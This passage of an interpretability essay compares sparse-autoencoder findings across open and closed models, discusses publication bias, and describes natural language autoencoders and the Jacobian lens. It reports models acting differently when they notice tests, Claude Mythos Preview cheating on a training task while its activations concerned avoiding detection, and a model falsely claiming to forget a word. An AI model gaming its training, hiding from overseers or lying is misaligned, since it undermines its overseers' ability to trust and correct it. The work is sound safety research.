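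Anthropic has continued to rely on private dictionaries. For Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, it withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. According to *White-Box Interpretability*'s summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE at about two thirds of the model's depth and used gradients to find the latents that most influenced its behaviour. These included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

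A company now uses such latents to inform the public about a model's safety, but it chooses which evidence to publish in the cards. Readers can't tell how many other latents fired in the same episode, or whether the latent labeled "avoiding suspicion" also fires when the model edits a detective story. These questions matter because labels in the Gemma and Llama studies have often turned out to be too broad or too narrow.

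### Opposite results on lying

In an experiment on dishonesty in Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a user asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so. Strengthening a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas made it admit that it could not forget the word. This finding was reported first in a closed model, and it suggested that researchers could make a model more honest by strengthening the right latent.

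By contrast, the party-game study by DeLeeuw and colleagues found that none of the more than 100 latents they chose for their deception-related labels stopped Llama 3.3 70B from lying. Someone who had read only the Claude result would have expected at least one of these latents to stop the model from lying.

How each group chose its latents could explain much of the difference. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the labels for a word. Anthropic chose a latent relevant to the particular exchange, and its label was about inner conflict, not deception. A label search on Llama would probably have missed an equivalent latent. For Mythos Preview, too, Anthropic started from latents with a measured influence on the output. The failed experiment is therefore better evidence against choosing latents by label than against Llama having any latent that affects honesty.

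The lies were also different. Claude gained nothing by falsely claiming to have forgotten a word, and may have been playing along. In the party game, the prompt gives the model a role and a reason to lie. A latent that corrects a polite falsehood might not affect a lie that serves a goal, in either Claude or Llama. Anthropic's example also involved only one kind of request, while the Llama test covered many latents and found none that worked.

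The dictionaries could matter too. Goodfire removed toxic features from the Llama dictionary before release, and these may have included some of the latents that would have worked. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Sonnet had about 34 million latents, far more than any that outsiders can download for a model of this kind.

An outside group could test the first explanation by repeating the word-forgetting request on Llama 3.3 70B, ranking the latents by their estimated effect on the false claim, and steering with the top ones in both the request and the party game. If steering worked on the request but not in the game, the type of lie would probably explain the difference. If it failed on both, the dictionary or the model would be the more likely cause. The comparison with Claude would remain incomplete, because only Anthropic can run the party game with Sonnet's latents.

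### Why matching pairs are weak evidence

People pair a finding in an open model with one in a closed model because the two match. A group that fails to reproduce a Claude finding in Gemma may blame its dictionary and publish nothing. A company that tests an open-model finding on its own model has even less reason to report a failure. The published pairs therefore overstate how often findings carry over.

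A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 40% of open-model findings hold in closed models, and that researchers publish 80% of the matches but only 10% of the mismatches. The share of published pairs that match is then:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84

Suppose 40% of findings from open models also held in closed models, and researchers were eight times as likely to publish a match as a mismatch. Three published comparisons would then all match about 60% of the time. If 90% of findings held, all three would match about 96% of the time, so three matches would be only 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate. If researchers were equally likely to publish matches and mismatches, three matches would be about 11 times as likely at the higher rate. These numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers, a short list of successes is weak evidence when researchers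 are much more likely to publish matches.

The pairs are also not independent. Anthropic's researchers knew about the Gemma study when they examined Haiku, and Vetter and colleagues borrowed the method and the preferred labels from earlier work. Arditi and Chen worked separately from OpenAI, but in a fellowship run by Anthropic. Large dictionaries also produce false leads, which are easy to mistake for a match.

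Deciding what counts as a match takes more judgement. The name-recognition pair matches on whether both models have latents for unknown names, but not on whether strengthening those latents makes a model decline to answer. The second question matters more to someone who wants to use a finding from Gemma to control Claude.

The order of discovery also matters for judging the value of open dictionaries. Researchers published findings on name recognition and test awareness in open models before Anthropic reported something similar in Claude. Name recognition is the clearer case for open dictionaries, because the first study used Gemma Scope and Anthropic's account cited it. For the misaligned persona, the closed result was published first. The open studies of that persona show that public dictionaries can help outsiders examine a company's claim, but they do not show that work on open models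 would have predicted it.

In a stronger test, an outside group would write down a prediction based on a finding in Gemma or Llama, specifying the prompts, the edit and the result that would count as failure. A developer would then run the test on its own model and publish the result either way. Anthropic could do this without releasing any weights, though readers would still have to trust its report. It has already reported at least one inconvenient result, the failed edit on the question about Michael Jordan.

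### Newer methods developed on Claude

In each matched pair, the two sides used different dictionaries, and often different kinds of tool. This mismatch may become less of a problem, because Anthropic released two newer methods for open models in 2026. One is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes an NLA as two language models, one that writes the text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. An SAE also compresses and rebuilds activations, but it uses a fixed list of latents instead of ordinary language.

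Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the company's own models. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the NLA descriptions of its activations were about avoiding detection. NLAs also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports in its abstract that automated auditors with NLAs did better than those without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, even without access to the model's training data.

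Anthropic also trained NLAs for the Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B chat models, and anyone can use them on Neuronpedia. Each NLA reads one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The free service allows 120 requests an hour of up to 16 tokens each, so a researcher could describe every token in about 15 passages of 128 tokens per hour. This is enough to study a few conversations, but not to measure how often something occurs in a large collection of text. A group with enough hardware could run the released models itself.

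Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs also sometimes confabulate their descriptions, and in May 2026 they asked for reliable benchmarks that developers couldn't easily game. A description with invented details may still help the second model rebuild the activation. SAE latents can be mislabeled too, but each has a fixed direction that researchers can test on other texts.

The other method is the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation would tend to promote later in the computation. Unlike the logit lens, it first estimates what the remaining layers usually do to the activation. *jspace-lenses*, an outside replication, gives the calculation for an activation h at layer l:

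J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

The matrix J_l records how much each entry of the final activation changes, on average, when an entry at layer l changes. The Jacobian lens multiplies the layer's activation by J_l, and W_U turns the result into a score for each word. In a toy example, activations have two entries, the final step scores "web" by the first entry and "spider" by the second, and a middle layer contains (2, 0). The logit lens ranks "web" first. If later layers usually turn each unit of the first entry into 0.2 units of "web" and 0.9 units of "spider", the Jacobian lens gets (0.4, 1.8) and ranks "spider" first.

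*Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) shows a similar case in an open Qwen model. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens ranks "spiders" first. By July 2026, Neuronpedia offered the lens for 12 models and ready-made files for 36, the largest of which was a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The lens takes much less work to prepare than a set of dictionaries. The Llama 3.1 8B version in the *jspace-lenses* release was fitted on 1,000 prompts and has one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for each of 32 layers, or about 537 million numbers in total. A Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents for just one layer of Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million. But the lens can only produce words from the model's vocabulary, and a property such as "this request resembles a safety test" may not correspond to any single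 word.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* treats the lens as a direct improvement on the logit lens. The review also points out that the lens shows what a model represents, but not how the model computes it. Circuit tracing with transcoders addresses how, so the lens doesn't replace transcoders. It may well replace SAEs in simple tasks such as finding a secret word, where the logit lens already did about as well as Gemma Scope.

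NLAs compete more directly with feature explorers. A researcher who wants a first idea of why a model gave a strange answer can read an NLA's description in minutes, without searching through latents. An SAE is more convenient for checking that idea, because its latents are numbered, give the same activations on every run, and can be counted over millions of tokens or edited one at a time.

Neuronpedia's developers have used NLAs and SAEs together. In the post that introduced NLAs, Lin and Chanin also announced SAEs for eight more models. They found that an NLA could sometimes label an SAE latent if they gave it the latent's direction in place of an activation. The label occasionally agreed with the texts that activate the latent, but they couldn't explain why this works and called the experiment unscientific. If the technique proves reliable, it would make labels cheaper and less dependent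 on which example texts a labelling model is given.

The first attempts to reproduce one model's findings in another with these tools have had mixed success. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Neuronpedia's public demonstration for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B includes an example of planning in poetry. Andy Xu trained an NLA for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lin and Chanin found that it handled simple concepts surprisingly well, but they could not reproduce the planning. The small model may not plan its rhymes, or its NLA may be too weak to describe the plan.
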